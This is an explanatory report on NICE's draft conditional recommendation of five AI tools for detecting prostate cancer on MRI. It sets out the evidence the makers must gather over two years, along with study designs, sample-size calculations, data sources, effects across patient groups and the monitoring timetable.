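Healthcare Today names the five recommended tools but does not explain why NICE treated hProstate and mdprostate differently. A need for more research cannot be the whole reason, because the five recommended tools need it too. According to pharmaphorum, NICE backed only temporary use of those five, pending more evidence on their value.

The product details in NICE's scope show that neither regulatory class nor existing NHS use explains why NICE recommended some tools and not others. mdprostate, which was not recommended, is in the same class as most of the recommended tools, and NICE listed no NHS use of ProstatID, which it recommended. The type of scan is also unlikely to be the reason. NICE listed hProstate, which was not recommended, only for the shorter scan without contrast, but mdprostate can use contrast images, and the recommended AI-Rad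 Companion Prostate MR does not use them.

The most likely explanation is that the committee had less or weaker evidence on hProstate and mdprostate than on the others. This is an inference from NICE's rules, under which a committee asks for more research when a product's benefits or value are too uncertain. The explanation fits hProstate particularly well, because the scope has no information on the tool's intended use or users, the patients it is unsuitable for, or whether it runs locally or in the cloud. However, its maker, hevi AI, could still have sent data to YHEC before the April deadline.

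The case of mdprostate is less clear. The scope describes it in detail, including its intended use in people aged 35 to 99 and a warning against using it on prostates smaller than 5 millilitres. Its maker, mediaire, had evidently supplied or published basic information about it, so any shortage was probably in studies of how well it works.

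## What the five tools must show

According to pharmaphorum's account of the draft guidance, the makers of all five tools must show during the two years how accurate the software is in ordinary NHS practice and how it affects the number of biopsies, the wait for a biopsy and a diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes. Prabhakar Rajan, the urologist who commented for the Science Media Centre, said researchers also need to find out whether the tools reduce overdiagnosis and work equally well across patient groups and NHS settings.

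Each comparison is with a qualified radiologist reading the scan without AI. The table matches each gap with outcomes from NICE's March scope. The last column is an inference from the problems NICE hoped the tools would solve, and NICE has not adopted it as criteria.

| Evidence gap | What researchers could measure | Result in a tool's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ordinary practice | Significant cancers found and missed, insignificant cancers found, scans the software cannot process | More significant cancers found, or as many with fewer false alarms |
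| Number of biopsies | People having a biopsy, samples taken from each, repeat MRI scans | Fewer biopsies without more missed cancers |
| Waiting time | Days to the report, biopsy, diagnosis or all-clear, and treatment | Shorter waits for people with cancer, without much longer waits for others |
| Radiologist capacity and workflow | Minutes per scan, report turnaround, effect of the radiologist's experience | Less time with no loss of accuracy, or better accuracy in the same time |
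| Patient outcomes | Complications, quality of life, progression of the cancer, survival | Fewer harms from biopsy and treatment, or longer or healthier lives |

### Essential evidence and pass marks

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* separates essential evidence gaps from other gaps. The committee cannot make a positive recommendation until the companies have addressed the essential gaps. Addressing the others strengthens a company's case. NICE used the same division in its draft plan for colonoscopy software.

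Both plans treat finding the disease as essential. In the colonoscopy assessment, the committee accepted that the software found more adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. It still wanted to know whether the software found more of the advanced adenomas and more sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth. A prostate tool could face a similar question, because the extra cancers it finds might be mostly harmless.

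pharmaphorum does not rank the five prostate gaps. Accuracy is very likely to be essential, since most of the other benefits depend on it. Long-term survival probably is not, at least as something to measure directly, because NICE's rules normally require that new data can resolve each listed uncertainty within three years.

Neither NICE's scope nor pharmaphorum's account mentions a numerical pass mark, such as a minimum sensitivity or a required fall in biopsies. The fracture plan has a section called "Minimum evidence standards", but it opens with weaknesses in the existing research, including small samples, a risk of bias and inconsistent results across groups such as children. NICE also stressed in a draft of the plan that it was suggesting an approach, not writing a study protocol.

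A single accuracy threshold would be hard to set because a tool can gain specificity by losing sensitivity. The closest equivalent is NICE's usual cost-effectiveness limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, since cost-effectiveness takes into account all of a tool's effects as well as its price.

### Accuracy in ordinary practice

In its scope, NICE asks for accuracy to be measured both per patient and per lesion, meaning each suspicious area. The two can differ if, for example, a radiologist marks a harmless area on the left of the prostate and misses a cancer on the right. The patient-level result is correct, because the patient has cancer and the radiologist flagged the scan, but the lesion-level result is wrong and the biopsy needle may go into the wrong side.

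Manufacturers often test their software on scans chosen differently from those in ordinary practice. Quibim's *Pivotal study validation results* (2025) describes a test of QP-Prostate on 228 past scans, about half of which showed significant cancer. Nine radiologists read the scans, then read them again four weeks later using the software. This is close to the comparison NICE wants, but the researchers chose the mix of patients, so the study cannot show how many biopsies a hospital would do. They also discarded two unsuitable scans, whereas a hospital has to report on the scans it gets or repeat them.

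PARADIGM, an international study led by University College London, is following patients prospectively, which should make its results more relevant to everyday care. But according to NICE's scope, it compares AI with radiologists, as PAIR-1 did, so it may not show how much the software helps a radiologist who uses it.

Accuracy also needs to be measured more than once. Experts told NICE that performance can drift after a software update or a change in how a hospital takes its scans. A tool that did well in the first six months could be doing worse by the time NICE reassesses it.

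### Fewer biopsies, more cancers found

This example is illustrative, and its figures differ from those in the earlier examples. Of 1,000 people having a first MRI scan, 350 have clinically significant cancer. Everyone with a suspicious scan has a biopsy, and nobody else does. Each biopsy finds any significant cancer that is present.

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% |
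| Specificity | 50% | 58% |
| Significant cancers found | 315 | 322 |
| Significant cancers missed | 35 | 28 |
| Biopsies in people without significant cancer | 325 | 273 |
| All biopsies | 640 | 595 |

With AI, the hospital does 45 fewer biopsies and finds seven more cancers. Most committees would probably welcome that result, depending on the price.

A fall in biopsies is not enough by itself. Suppose a second tool has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 66%. The hospital would do only 522 biopsies, but it would find 301 cancers, 14 fewer than the radiologist finds alone. The share of biopsies that find significant cancer would rise from 49% to 58%, compared with 54% for the first tool, so a hospital that judged the tools by this share would prefer the second even though it misses more cancers.

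### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, which is its power. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. If one group has scans read with AI and a separate group has them read without, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

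Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities or the two specificities, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level.

The formula gives about 605 people without significant cancer per group for the rise in specificity from 50% to 58%. They make up 65% of those scanned, so each group needs about 930 people. For the rise in sensitivity from 90% to 92%, the formula gives about 3,210 people with significant cancer per group. Only 35% of those scanned have it, so each group needs about 9,200 people, or 18,400 across both groups.

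A company could therefore show that its tool prevents unnecessary biopsies long before it could show that the tool finds more cancers. It might instead try to show that sensitivity is not much worse with the tool. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups and the researchers allow a difference of five percentage points, about 1,600 people per group would be enough. But a five-point drop would mean 17 or 18 more missed cancers per 1,000 people scanned, which many patients would not consider small.

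A study needs fewer people if the same scans are read with and without AI, because both readings then cover the same cancers. Only cancers found in one reading but not the other help to show a difference between the two. If the radiologist finds 4% of the cancers only with AI and 2% only without it, a study would need about 3,400 people in total to detect the two-point gain. If the figures were 6% and 4%, it would need about 5,600.

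Health Tech World expected the NHS pilot of Prostate Intelligence to cover around 10,000 scans. That would be enough for this kind of comparison if radiologists read every scan with and without the tool and researchers established who had cancer. If the scans were split into two separate groups of 5,000, the groups would be too small to detect the gain in sensitivity. The results would apply only to Prostate Intelligence, so the other four companies need studies of their own.

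### Missed cancers and clear scans

These calculations assume that researchers know who has cancer, but people with clear scans seldom have a biopsy. In the example, the radiologist alone clears 360 people, 35 of whom have significant cancer, and with AI clears 405, 28 of whom have it. The hospital's records would include the 315 and 322 cancers it found but not the 35 and 28 it missed, so nobody could calculate the sensitivity from them.

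Simply comparing the number of cancers found from each group's scans would require about 70,000 people per group instead of 9,200, because using AI would lead to a cancer being found in only an additional 0.7% of the people scanned.

People who choose a biopsy despite a clear scan probably have higher PSA levels or more worrying family histories than those who decline, so the number of cancers among them would be a poor guide to the number among everyone else.

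Researchers can instead follow people with clear scans, but they need to decide for how long. *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* sets out the PI-RADS steering committee's standards for AI that reads scans of people who have not had a biopsy. It requires at least two years of follow-up before researchers can count a scan as truly negative. In its test of QP-Prostate, Quibim accepted only one year of follow-up where there was no biopsy, with another MRI scan or a stable or falling PSA level.

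Only people scanned on the first day of the two-year evidence period could complete two years of follow-up before it ends. NICE could accept a shorter follow-up, or the companies could add people scanned before the period began. NICE acknowledged a similar difficulty in its draft colonoscopy plan, saying that useful data on bowel cancers appearing after a colonoscopy would require a long enough collection period.

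Reading the same scans with and without AI avoids part of the problem. If everyone flagged by either reading has a biopsy, researchers can compare how many cancers each reading found without knowing how many both missed. For instance, they could learn that AI helped a radiologist find 2% more cancers, but not whether the radiologist's sensitivity was 90% or 80%.

### Waiting for a biopsy and a diagnosis

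A hospital can measure waiting times from its own records, including the days from referral to scan, from scan to report, and from report to biopsy and diagnosis. NICE also lists the time to rule out cancer. Amy Rylance of the charity Prostate Cancer UK told Healthcare Today that a quicker all-clear would reduce stress for people without the disease.

Moving urgent scans forward can shorten their wait without changing the average wait for all scans. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and a radiologist reads four a day. If scans read on the first day count as waiting one day, the average wait is three days. If the software moves seven high-risk scans to the front, their average wait falls to about 1.4 days and the average for the other 13 rises to about 3.8. The overall average is still three days because the radiologist still reads four scans a day.

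This trade-off could be worthwhile, since the people at the front of the queue are more likely to need a biopsy. But someone with cancer whom the software wrongly rates as low risk would wait longer than before. Researchers should therefore report waiting times separately for people with significant cancer, including the longest waits among those the software placed near the back.

A faster report also helps only if the next stage has spare capacity. When a biopsy clinic is full for three weeks, a report that arrives two days earlier may just add two days to the wait between report and biopsy. Cutting biopsies from 640 to 595, as in the example, would free about 7% of the clinic's appointments, so better specificity could shorten waits even if the software did not speed up reporting.

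The pilot of Prostate Intelligence aims to speed up diagnosis by as much as a month, according to Digital Health. To attribute any improvement to the software, researchers would need to account for other changes made at the same time, such as additional staff or same-day biopsy appointments. This would be difficult if they compared a hospital only with its own past performance, and comparing it with similar hospitals that don't use the software would be a better check.

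### Radiologists' time

The simplest measure of capacity is how many minutes a radiologist needs to read and report a scan. Software that measures the prostate automatically might save two minutes per scan, but checking the areas it marks might take three. Over 1,000 scans, that would add about 17 hours of radiologist time, or save 17 hours if the figures were reversed.

Timing should start when the radiologist opens the scan and end when the report is complete, so that it includes any delay caused by the software. Experts told NICE that risk scores and heat maps, which colour the suspicious areas, are most useful inside the hospital's image archive. A radiologist who has to open a separate program to see them may lose much of the time the tool saves. Researchers should also keep measuring beyond the first few weeks, because radiologists are still learning to use the tools during that period.

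Some of the savings could come after the report is written. NICE's scope links unclear reports to extra consultations with radiologists and unnecessary meetings of the cancer team. If the software makes reports clearer, a radiologist might spend just as long on each scan but less time answering questions about it. A study that timed only the reading of scans would not measure this saving.

The most useful result may differ between hospitals. A specialist centre whose radiologists are already very accurate would benefit mainly from saved time. In a hospital without a specialist, better accuracy could justify the software even if each scan took slightly longer to read. NICE asked for evidence on how a radiologist's experience affects accuracy and reading time, which would help to distinguish these cases.

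### Patient outcomes

Researchers can measure some effects on patients within weeks. They could count infections and other complications after biopsies, and survey people about anxiety and quality of life before the scan and after the result. The differences may be small. If 2% of biopsies caused a serious complication (an invented figure), avoiding 45 biopsies per 1,000 people scanned would prevent about one serious complication.

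Two years is too short to judge survival, because few of the people whose cancer the software helped to find early would have died by then. In the example, AI leads to seven more diagnoses per 1,000 people. Even if one of those seven lived longer as a result, the benefit might not appear for a decade.

Survival after diagnosis can also be misleading over longer periods. Suppose AI leads to a diagnosis in 2027 instead of 2029, but the patient dies in 2035 either way. Survival after diagnosis rises from six years to eight, although the patient lives no longer. Researchers can avoid this effect, known as lead-time bias, by counting deaths among everyone scanned, starting from the date of the scan.

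By the end of the two years, NICE will probably have to rely on earlier signs, such as the grade of cancer at diagnosis, and use a model to estimate long-term effects from them. But if the average grade falls after a hospital adopts a tool, the software may be helping to find dangerous cancers earlier, or it may be helping to find more harmless ones. Counting significant and insignificant cancers separately, per 1,000 people scanned, would help to distinguish the two.

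### Groups in whom the tools may work differently

Researchers also need to check the results for each group that NICE warned may be under-represented in the data behind the software. In the fracture plan, NICE asked for representative study samples that take account of age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status.

For Black men, the useful comparison is between readings of their scans with and without AI. Suppose radiologists working alone have a sensitivity of 80% for Black men and 90% for everyone else, and with AI these figures rise to 86% and 92%. The tool has improved the results more for Black men and narrowed the gap. If a study reported only the figures with AI, the remaining gap could look like a failure of the software, and nobody could tell whether the tool had helped or harmed Black men.

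Even large studies may give imprecise results for Black men. If 5% of the 10,000 people in a study were Black, and 35% of those had significant cancer, the study would include about 175 Black men with the disease. A measured sensitivity of 92% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction, which is twice the gain in the example. Companies may need to recruit more patients from hospitals that serve large Black communities, or combine results from several studies of the same tool.

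Younger men will be even harder to study, because a hospital may see very few patients aged 40 or under in two years. This evidence is likely to cover a much narrower age range than the tools are approved for. Prostate Intelligence is intended for people aged 21 and over, and QP-Prostate for people over 18.

Researchers can identify people with a family history only if hospitals record it consistently. This matters particularly for DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID, whose intended uses specifically include this group.

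Researchers need to measure how often the software cannot be used for people with metal implants or unusual anatomy, and how accurate it is when it can. According to NICE's equality assessment, most modern joint replacements are compatible with MRI, so ProstatID's exclusion of people with metal hips affects patients who can still have the scan. QP-Prostate excludes people whose implants affect image quality, and Siemens Healthineers says implants can affect the performance of AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR. In its scope, NICE asks for the proportion of people excluded and the reasons.

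Trans women could also be disadvantaged. They usually keep their prostate after gender-affirming surgery, and some take anti-androgens, drugs that block testosterone. ProstatID is unsuitable for anyone who has used these drugs in the previous six months. Any one study is likely to include few trans women, so a hospital may have to rely on the list of exclusions instead of accuracy figures.

Where people live may also matter. Smaller regional centres may offer only the shorter scan without contrast, and some rural areas have no specialist in reading prostate scans. Results from large teaching hospitals alone would not show how well the tools work there.

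## Who collects the evidence and how

The five companies are almost certainly responsible for producing this evidence. pharmaphorum reported what the tools must show but not who would run the studies, so the best guide is what NICE has done elsewhere. For colonoscopy software and software that detects spinal fractures, NICE made the companies responsible for ensuring that data are collected and analysed. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring*, which covers software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy, gives that responsibility to the developers. The HealthTech manual, which governs the prostate assessment, also makes companies responsible for filling gaps in the evidence.

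### What companies, hospitals and NICE each do

A company can pay a university to run its study, but it needs hospitals to take part because they hold the scans and biopsy results. NICE's final colonoscopy guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, requires companies to confirm that they have agreements in place to generate the evidence. An agreement for a prostate tool would need to specify which data the hospital supplies, who extracts them and who pays for the work.

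That guidance also allows the software to be used only if someone is generating the evidence in NICE's plan and the product has regulatory approval, including approval under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). These criteria cover matters such as clinical safety, data protection and security. If NICE applies the same conditions to the prostate tools, then before using one, a hospital should check its DTAC approval and ask the company which study is running. A hospital that joins the study would have to record the agreed data for each patient.

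The hospital should also start measuring before it installs the tool. It can get last year's waiting times from its records, but it can't measure afterwards how long radiologists took to read scans without AI.

NICE checks the companies' progress and assesses the results afterwards, but it does not run the studies. NICE's *Evidence generation plan* (2025) for colonoscopy software gives NHS England the separate role of providing guidance on commissioning and buying the products.

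This arrangement leaves companies in charge of testing products they want to sell. A company could try several definitions of clinically significant cancer and emphasise the one that makes its tool look best. Publishing the definition and the main outcomes before the study starts would make this harder, as would having independent researchers analyse the data. If all five companies used the same definition, NICE could compare their results more easily.

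### Who pays for the studies

The companies have to organise the funding, but two of them already have public money. Radiology Business's *Health system spends nearly $7M on AI to boost prostate MRI performance* reported NHS awards of over $3 million to Lucida Medical, which makes Prostate Intelligence, and $3.5 million to Quibim, which makes QP-Prostate. The awards were part of nearly $20 million for seven projects. NHS England is also funding the pilot of Prostate Intelligence, though that funding may overlap with Lucida Medical's award.

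Other companies might have to pay for their own studies or compete for grants. In the radiotherapy plan, NICE said support would be available through a competition facilitated by the Office for Life Sciences, a government unit, if the business case was approved. pharmaphorum mentions no similar scheme for the prostate tools.

The work also takes up hospital staff time. If collecting and checking the data takes ten minutes per patient, 1,000 patients would require about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. A hospital short of radiology staff may refuse to take part unless the company pays for that time.

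ProstatID's maker, Bot Image, may have the most to do. NICE listed no NHS use of the tool in March 2026, so the company may have to find hospitals, agree terms and connect the software before it can collect any NHS data. If that took nine months, 15 months of the two years would be left.

### Randomised trials

NICE prefers well-conducted randomised trials for comparing approaches, although it also considers other kinds of study. In a randomised trial of a prostate tool, researchers would randomly assign each patient's scan to be read by a radiologist with or without AI. The two groups should then be similar in age, PSA level and everything else, so the tool would be the most likely explanation for any large difference in biopsies.

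The main risk is that using the software changes how radiologists read scans without it. A radiologist who has seen the software mark small tumours in an unusual place may start looking there on every scan. The unaided readings would then improve, and the tool would seem less useful than it is.

Waiting times can be misleading in the opposite direction. If the software moves urgent scans to the front of a shared queue, it makes patients in the group without AI wait longer, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning hospitals, rather than individual patients, to use the tool.

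### Before-and-after studies

NICE proposed a before-and-after study for the radiotherapy software. With a prostate tool, a hospital might record its results for six months before installing the software and six months after. This design is cheaper than a randomised trial and suits a hospital that wants to use the tool for everyone.

The weakness is that other things change over time, including the patients. Suppose publicity about prostate cancer brings in more people at low risk, so that the share of patients with clinically significant cancer falls from 35% to 30%. If the radiologist's sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 50%, and everyone with a suspicious scan has a biopsy, the number of biopsies falls from 640 to 620 per 1,000 people. Anyone who ignored the change in patients would wrongly attribute the 20 fewer biopsies to the tool.

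Researchers can adjust for differences in age, PSA level and family history if hospitals record them. They can also examine a longer period before installation to see whether the results were already changing.

### Comparisons between hospitals

Hospitals that don't use AI can show what would probably have happened without it. Suppose the average wait for a report falls from six days to four in hospitals with the tool, and from six days to five in hospitals without it. The tool is credited with one day of the two-day improvement, because waits also fell by a day in the hospitals without it.

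However, hospitals that choose to buy AI may differ from the rest. They may have better computers, more specialist radiologists or managers who are already reorganising the clinic. Measuring both groups before the tool arrives helps, but does not remove the problem if the adopting hospitals would have improved faster without it.

A stepped-wedge trial, which staggers the tool's introduction, would deal with this better. Every hospital eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have started. This design would suit a rollout across several hospitals, since the company rarely has the staff to install the software everywhere at once.

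Comparing hospitals requires more patients than comparing individuals. Patients at one hospital share the same scanners and radiologists, so their results tend to be alike. A standard formula estimates how many unrelated patients would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of patients, m is the number at each hospital, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. With 10,000 patients spread evenly over 15 hospitals, m is about 667. If ρ is only 0.01, the effective number of patients is about 1,300. The formula applies when each hospital either uses AI throughout or never uses it. Collecting data from each hospital before and after it gets the tool can recover much of the loss.

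### Reading each scan both ways

The most efficient way to study accuracy is to have each scan read with and without AI. A radiologist could record a score, open the software's results and then record a final score.

The second look might help even without the software, because people sometimes notice things they missed the first time. A radiologist who knows the software will help later may also take less care in the first reading. Both effects would make the tool look better than it is. Researchers can separate the two readings by several weeks and vary their order, as long as they use past scans or the patient's care does not depend on the later reading.

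With new patients, two radiologists could read each scan on the same day, one with AI and one without, with the roles assigned at random. The patient would be offered a biopsy if either reading was suspicious. At 15 minutes per reading, the extra readings for 10,000 scans would take 2,500 hours, which is a lot to ask of departments already short of radiologists.

This design cannot show whether AI shortens the wait for a biopsy, because both readings affect when the same patient is biopsied. A company could therefore have a few thousand scans read both ways to measure accuracy, and stagger the introduction of AI to measure waiting times and workload.

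### Where the data would come from

Hospitals already record much of what the studies need, but in different systems. The table lists the main sources.

| Source | What it can supply | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology information system | Times of the scan and the report, and who wrote the report | Whether the patient had cancer, or what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI results |
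| Image archive | Scans for a second reading | The diagnosis |
| The software's own log | Version, risk score and failed scans | Whether the radiologist agreed |
| Pathology records | Cancer grade and number of samples | Cancer in people who had no biopsy |
| Cancer waiting-time records | Dates of urgent referral, diagnosis or all-clear, and treatment | Whether AI helped to read the scan |
| National Prostate Cancer Audit | Stage and treatment of people with a diagnosis | False alarms in people without cancer |
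| Patient surveys | Anxiety and quality of life | Accuracy, or the experience of people who don't reply |

The National Prostate Cancer Audit would be useful for checking how patients fare after diagnosis, but not for measuring specificity. To measure specificity, researchers would have to start with a list of everyone scanned and then find their later results, including any diagnosis made at another hospital.

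In its radiotherapy plan, NICE suggested using regional secure data environments, which bring together records from GPs, hospitals and other sources for research. These could help follow up people whose scans were clear, since their later PSA results may be in GP records. NICE also said that a central coordinating point, which follows up missing data, effectively keeps the records complete and accurate.

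Companies need to arrange access to registry data early. In its draft colonoscopy plan, NICE told them to be proactive about contacting national data registries. If a company asks for access only when its study is ending, the two years could run out before the data arrive.

### One patient's data

A hypothetical case shows how the records fit together. A GP urgently refers a man with a high PSA level, and his cancer waiting-time records start from the referral date. He has his scan five days later. The radiology system records the time of the scan, and the image archive stores the images and sends a copy to the software. The software returns a risk score and marks a suspicious area, and its log records which version it was running.

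A hospital is taking part in a study, so its radiologist first reads a scan without the AI tool and scores it 2. After seeing the area the tool marked, the radiologist changes the score to 4. The radiology system normally stores only the final report, so the study team has to save the first score separately.

On day 9 the patient has a biopsy, and on day 14 the laboratory reports cancer of grade group 2. The hospital records the date it tells him the diagnosis. A data manager then links the records, replaces his name and NHS number with a code, and sends the linked records to the researchers.

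The study team can now count this as a significant cancer that the radiologist found with AI and would probably have missed without it. If the team had lost the original score of 2, the records would show only a score of 4 and a correct diagnosis, and nobody could tell that the software had made a difference.

If both scores had been 2 and the patient had declined a biopsy, his data would still be incomplete on day 14, and the researchers would have to follow him up.

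### The NHS pilot of Prostate Intelligence

Several studies that could help were under way or planned before NICE published the draft guidance.

| Study | Design | Size and timing | Gaps it could help to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate Intelligence in Leeds | One-day diagnosis with AI | About 100 men at first, from early 2026 | Waiting times |
| Prostate Intelligence at up to 15 hospitals | Use in NHS care | About 10,000 scans | Accuracy, biopsies and workload, if there is a suitable comparison |
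| PARADIGM | Prospective, international comparison of AI with radiologists | No size or end date in NICE's scope | Accuracy of AI reading alone |
| US study of AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Radiologist alone, radiologist with AI, and AI alone | One centre, still recruiting in March 2026 | Accuracy with and without AI |

The Leeds part of the pilot would offer all investigations within one day. It aims to increase the number of patients who have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer faster*. National Health Executive's *AI-powered prostate cancer diagnosis to speed up treatment and save lives* reported that about 100 men would initially use the new pathway.

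A hundred men could be enough to show a large improvement in waiting times. If 80 of them had an answer within 28 days, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. A hundred would be too few to measure accuracy well. If 35 of the men had significant cancer, missing two of them would give a sensitivity of 94%, and missing four would give 89%.

To separate the software's effect from that of the immediate biopsy appointments, researchers could compare Leeds with a one-day clinic where radiologists read scans promptly without AI.

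The wider pilot could provide much more evidence, but its value depends on what the hospitals record. Ten thousand scans read only with AI would show how often the software fails and how many people have biopsies, but not how many biopsies those people would have had without the software.

National Health Executive reported that Prostate Intelligence can detect high-risk lesions with "up to 95% accuracy". That is a best-case figure, and NICE will need further evidence, including how often the software flags people without significant cancer.

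Oliver Hulson, the consultant radiologist leading the Leeds trial, is also on NICE's list of experts for the assessment. This gives NICE access to someone with practical experience of introducing the software, but his dual role is also a reason to have people outside the pilot analyse its results.

### PARADIGM and the American study

PARADIGM tests whether AI is non-inferior to radiologists at diagnosing clinically significant cancer. Alexander Ng, the PhD student leading the trial at University College London, said it would use the highest level of clinical evidence, according to MedImaging's *International study assesses AI for prostate cancer MRI interpretation*.

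PARADIGM's results could matter most for using AI to decide the order in which radiologists read scans. The software ranks the scans before a radiologist has seen them, so its accuracy without a radiologist determines which patients with cancer end up near the back of the queue.

NICE's scope, *AI technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), does not identify the software in PARADIGM. If that software is not one of the five recommended tools, the study could strengthen the general case for AI without filling an evidence gap for any of the tools' makers.

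The American study compares radiologists with and without AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, and could also show whether they use the software well. If the AI alone finds a cancer that a radiologist using it misses, the radiologist may have dismissed a correct warning.

The American study's results may not transfer fully to the NHS, because it has only one centre, whose scanners, patients and radiologists may differ from those in an English district general hospital. Siemens Healthineers would still need NHS data on waiting times and workload. The scope gives no end date for this study either, so neither it nor PARADIGM is certain to report within the two years.

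QP-Prostate's rollout at seven UK hospitals could also produce NHS evidence if Quibim and the hospitals collect comparison data. DeepHealth could seek data from the company that uses its software to read scans remotely for NHS trusts, but the trusts would have to supply the biopsy results.

### Hospital computers and patient data

NICE notes in the scope that the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that AI fit as seamlessly as possible into the systems radiologists already use for images and reports. If only hospitals with good systems join the studies, the results will probably overstate how well the tools work elsewhere. Companies could reduce this bias by paying to connect the tools at some less well-equipped hospitals, and by reporting how long installation took and how many hospitals gave up.

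Data protection affects both the use of the software and the research. According to the scope, DeepHealth Prostate and QP-Prostate run only in the cloud, while the other three recommended tools can also run on a hospital's own computers. A hospital using a cloud service has to find out where the company stores the scans, who can see them and whether the company may use them to develop new products.

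The software can analyse a scan without data on what happened to the patient, but researchers studying it have to link that scan to a biopsy result and perhaps years of follow-up. NICE warns that someone might re-identify a patient even from data without names. The risk rises as researchers add details, since a hospital may have scanned only one 38-year-old with a particular genetic condition in a given month.

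One solution is to keep the linked records inside the hospital or a secure data environment and give the company only the overall results. This protects patients better than sending the company a file on each person, and lets independent researchers check the analysis. But it may take longer to set up, because each hospital has to approve it.

### When the software changes during a study

A company may release a new version of its software halfway through the two years. Suppose radiologists using the old version find 450 of 500 significant cancers in the first year, and radiologists using the new version find 470 of 500 in the second. Their combined sensitivity is 92%, but it was 90% with the old version and 94% with the new version, now on sale. If hospitals update at different times, researchers cannot separate the results by date alone, so they need to record the version used for each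 scan.

The company could keep one version in place until the study ends. This would make the results easier to interpret, but it would delay improvements for patients, and urgent safety or security fixes would still have to be made during the study. By the end of the study, the company might also be selling a version that nobody had tested in NHS care.

Alternatively, it could run both versions on a stored set of scans from patients whose diagnosis is known. This works because the algorithms do not change during clinical use, so researchers can see exactly which results the update changed. Suitable collections already exist. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) describes a test of Prostate Intelligence on scans from UK hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The researchers compared the software's results with the original radiologists' interpretations, which were made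 with support from a multidisciplinary team.

Testing an update on stored scans cannot show how radiologists will respond to it. A new version might give the same risk scores but display them more prominently, leading radiologists to accept more of its suggestions, including wrong ones. After a major change, the company would therefore also need to test the new version with radiologists reading some new scans.

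NICE asks companies that make colonoscopy software to report as soon as possible any significant changes that could affect the evidence. A company with a prostate MRI tool would be wise to agree with NICE in advance what counts as significant. Changing the cut-off for flagging a scan may involve little new code but could alter the number of cancers found and the number of biopsies.

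## What happens to each tool after two years

The two years had probably not begun by 2 December 2026, when Healthcare Today still described the guidance as a draft. Under NICE's HealthTech manual, monitoring starts on the day NICE publishes the final guidance and the evidence generation plan. The length could also change, since National Health Executive described the two-year period as a NICE proposal.

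NICE's original timetable left 72 days between the end of the consultation and publication. The same gap after 13 November would put publication in late January 2027 and the end of the two years in late January 2029. A serious challenge to the final draft could delay both dates by eight weeks or more. Stakeholders have 21 days to submit a challenge, NICE then has 21 days to examine it, and a review panel, if needed, meets within 35 days after that. The dates in the rest of this section are based on publication in late January 2027.

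### What NICE checks during the two years

Press accounts of the draft do not describe the monitoring terms for the prostate tools, so the manual is the best guide. In July 2027, six months after publication, NICE would contact each company to confirm that it is cooperating and has begun generating evidence. In January 2028 NICE could ask for a progress summary, and ideally the company would share its study protocol. Companies then report every year, so the next report would be due in January 2029, when the two-year period ends.

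The terms for colonoscopy software are similar. In its draft plan, NICE said it would contact the companies within six months to confirm that agreements to generate the evidence were in place, and then every year to confirm that the companies were collecting and analysing data as planned.

Over two years, this schedule gives NICE only two routine checks while a company still has time to correct a problem. A company that first shared its protocol in January 2028 would have one year left. If its study followed each patient for six months after the scan, it could recruit only in the first six months of that year. Between checks, companies should tell NICE about safety concerns or any substantial risk that they will not collect the evidence as planned.

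A company that finishes early can submit its results at one of the checks and ask NICE to reassess its tool. NICE may agree, but it considers how far the other companies have got and how soon the period ends. It can postpone the review to assess all the companies' evidence together. NICE expects most reassessments to happen after the full period, so a company may gain little by finishing six months ahead of its competitors.

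### Why two years when colonoscopy software got four

Neither pharmaphorum nor National Health Executive reports NICE's reason for choosing two years. NICE gave colonoscopy software four years and radiotherapy contouring software three.

The most likely explanation is that the committees wanted to know different things. According to Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer*, Neil Hawkins, vice-chair of the committee that assessed the colonoscopy tools, said it had clear evidence that they help doctors find more polyps, but needed to understand how this translates into preventing cancer and saving lives. Researchers can find that out only by waiting to see who develops bowel cancer. Most of the prostate evidence, such as the number of biopsies and the time radiologists spend on each scan, is available within weeks or months of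 the scan. Survival is the exception, because even four years would be too short to show whether the tools affect it.

NICE also assessed the colonoscopy software under a different manual, as diagnostics guidance. The prostate guidance falls under the HealthTech manual, which applies to guidance that NICE started developing after 14 July 2025 and allows more than three years only in exceptional circumstances. That explains why four years was unlikely for the prostate tools, but not why NICE chose two years instead of three.

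Shortly before the committee first meets, NICE also assesses how feasible it is to collect the evidence, based on the number and complexity of new studies, existing data sources and likely funding. The NHS was already funding the use of Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate, so NICE may have concluded that results could arrive quickly. If so, the timetable suits those two tools better than ProstatID, which gets the same two years but had no listed NHS use in March 2026.

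### Early withdrawal and missing evidence

NICE can withdraw or change the recommendation for any one tool at any stage, without changing the others. The manual gives several possible reasons:

- the NHS can no longer obtain the tool
- NICE cannot contact the company
- the company volunteers to withdraw
- there are significant safety or regulatory concerns
- the company is not taking part in evidence generation
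- the evidence it is generating will not resolve the essential uncertainties.

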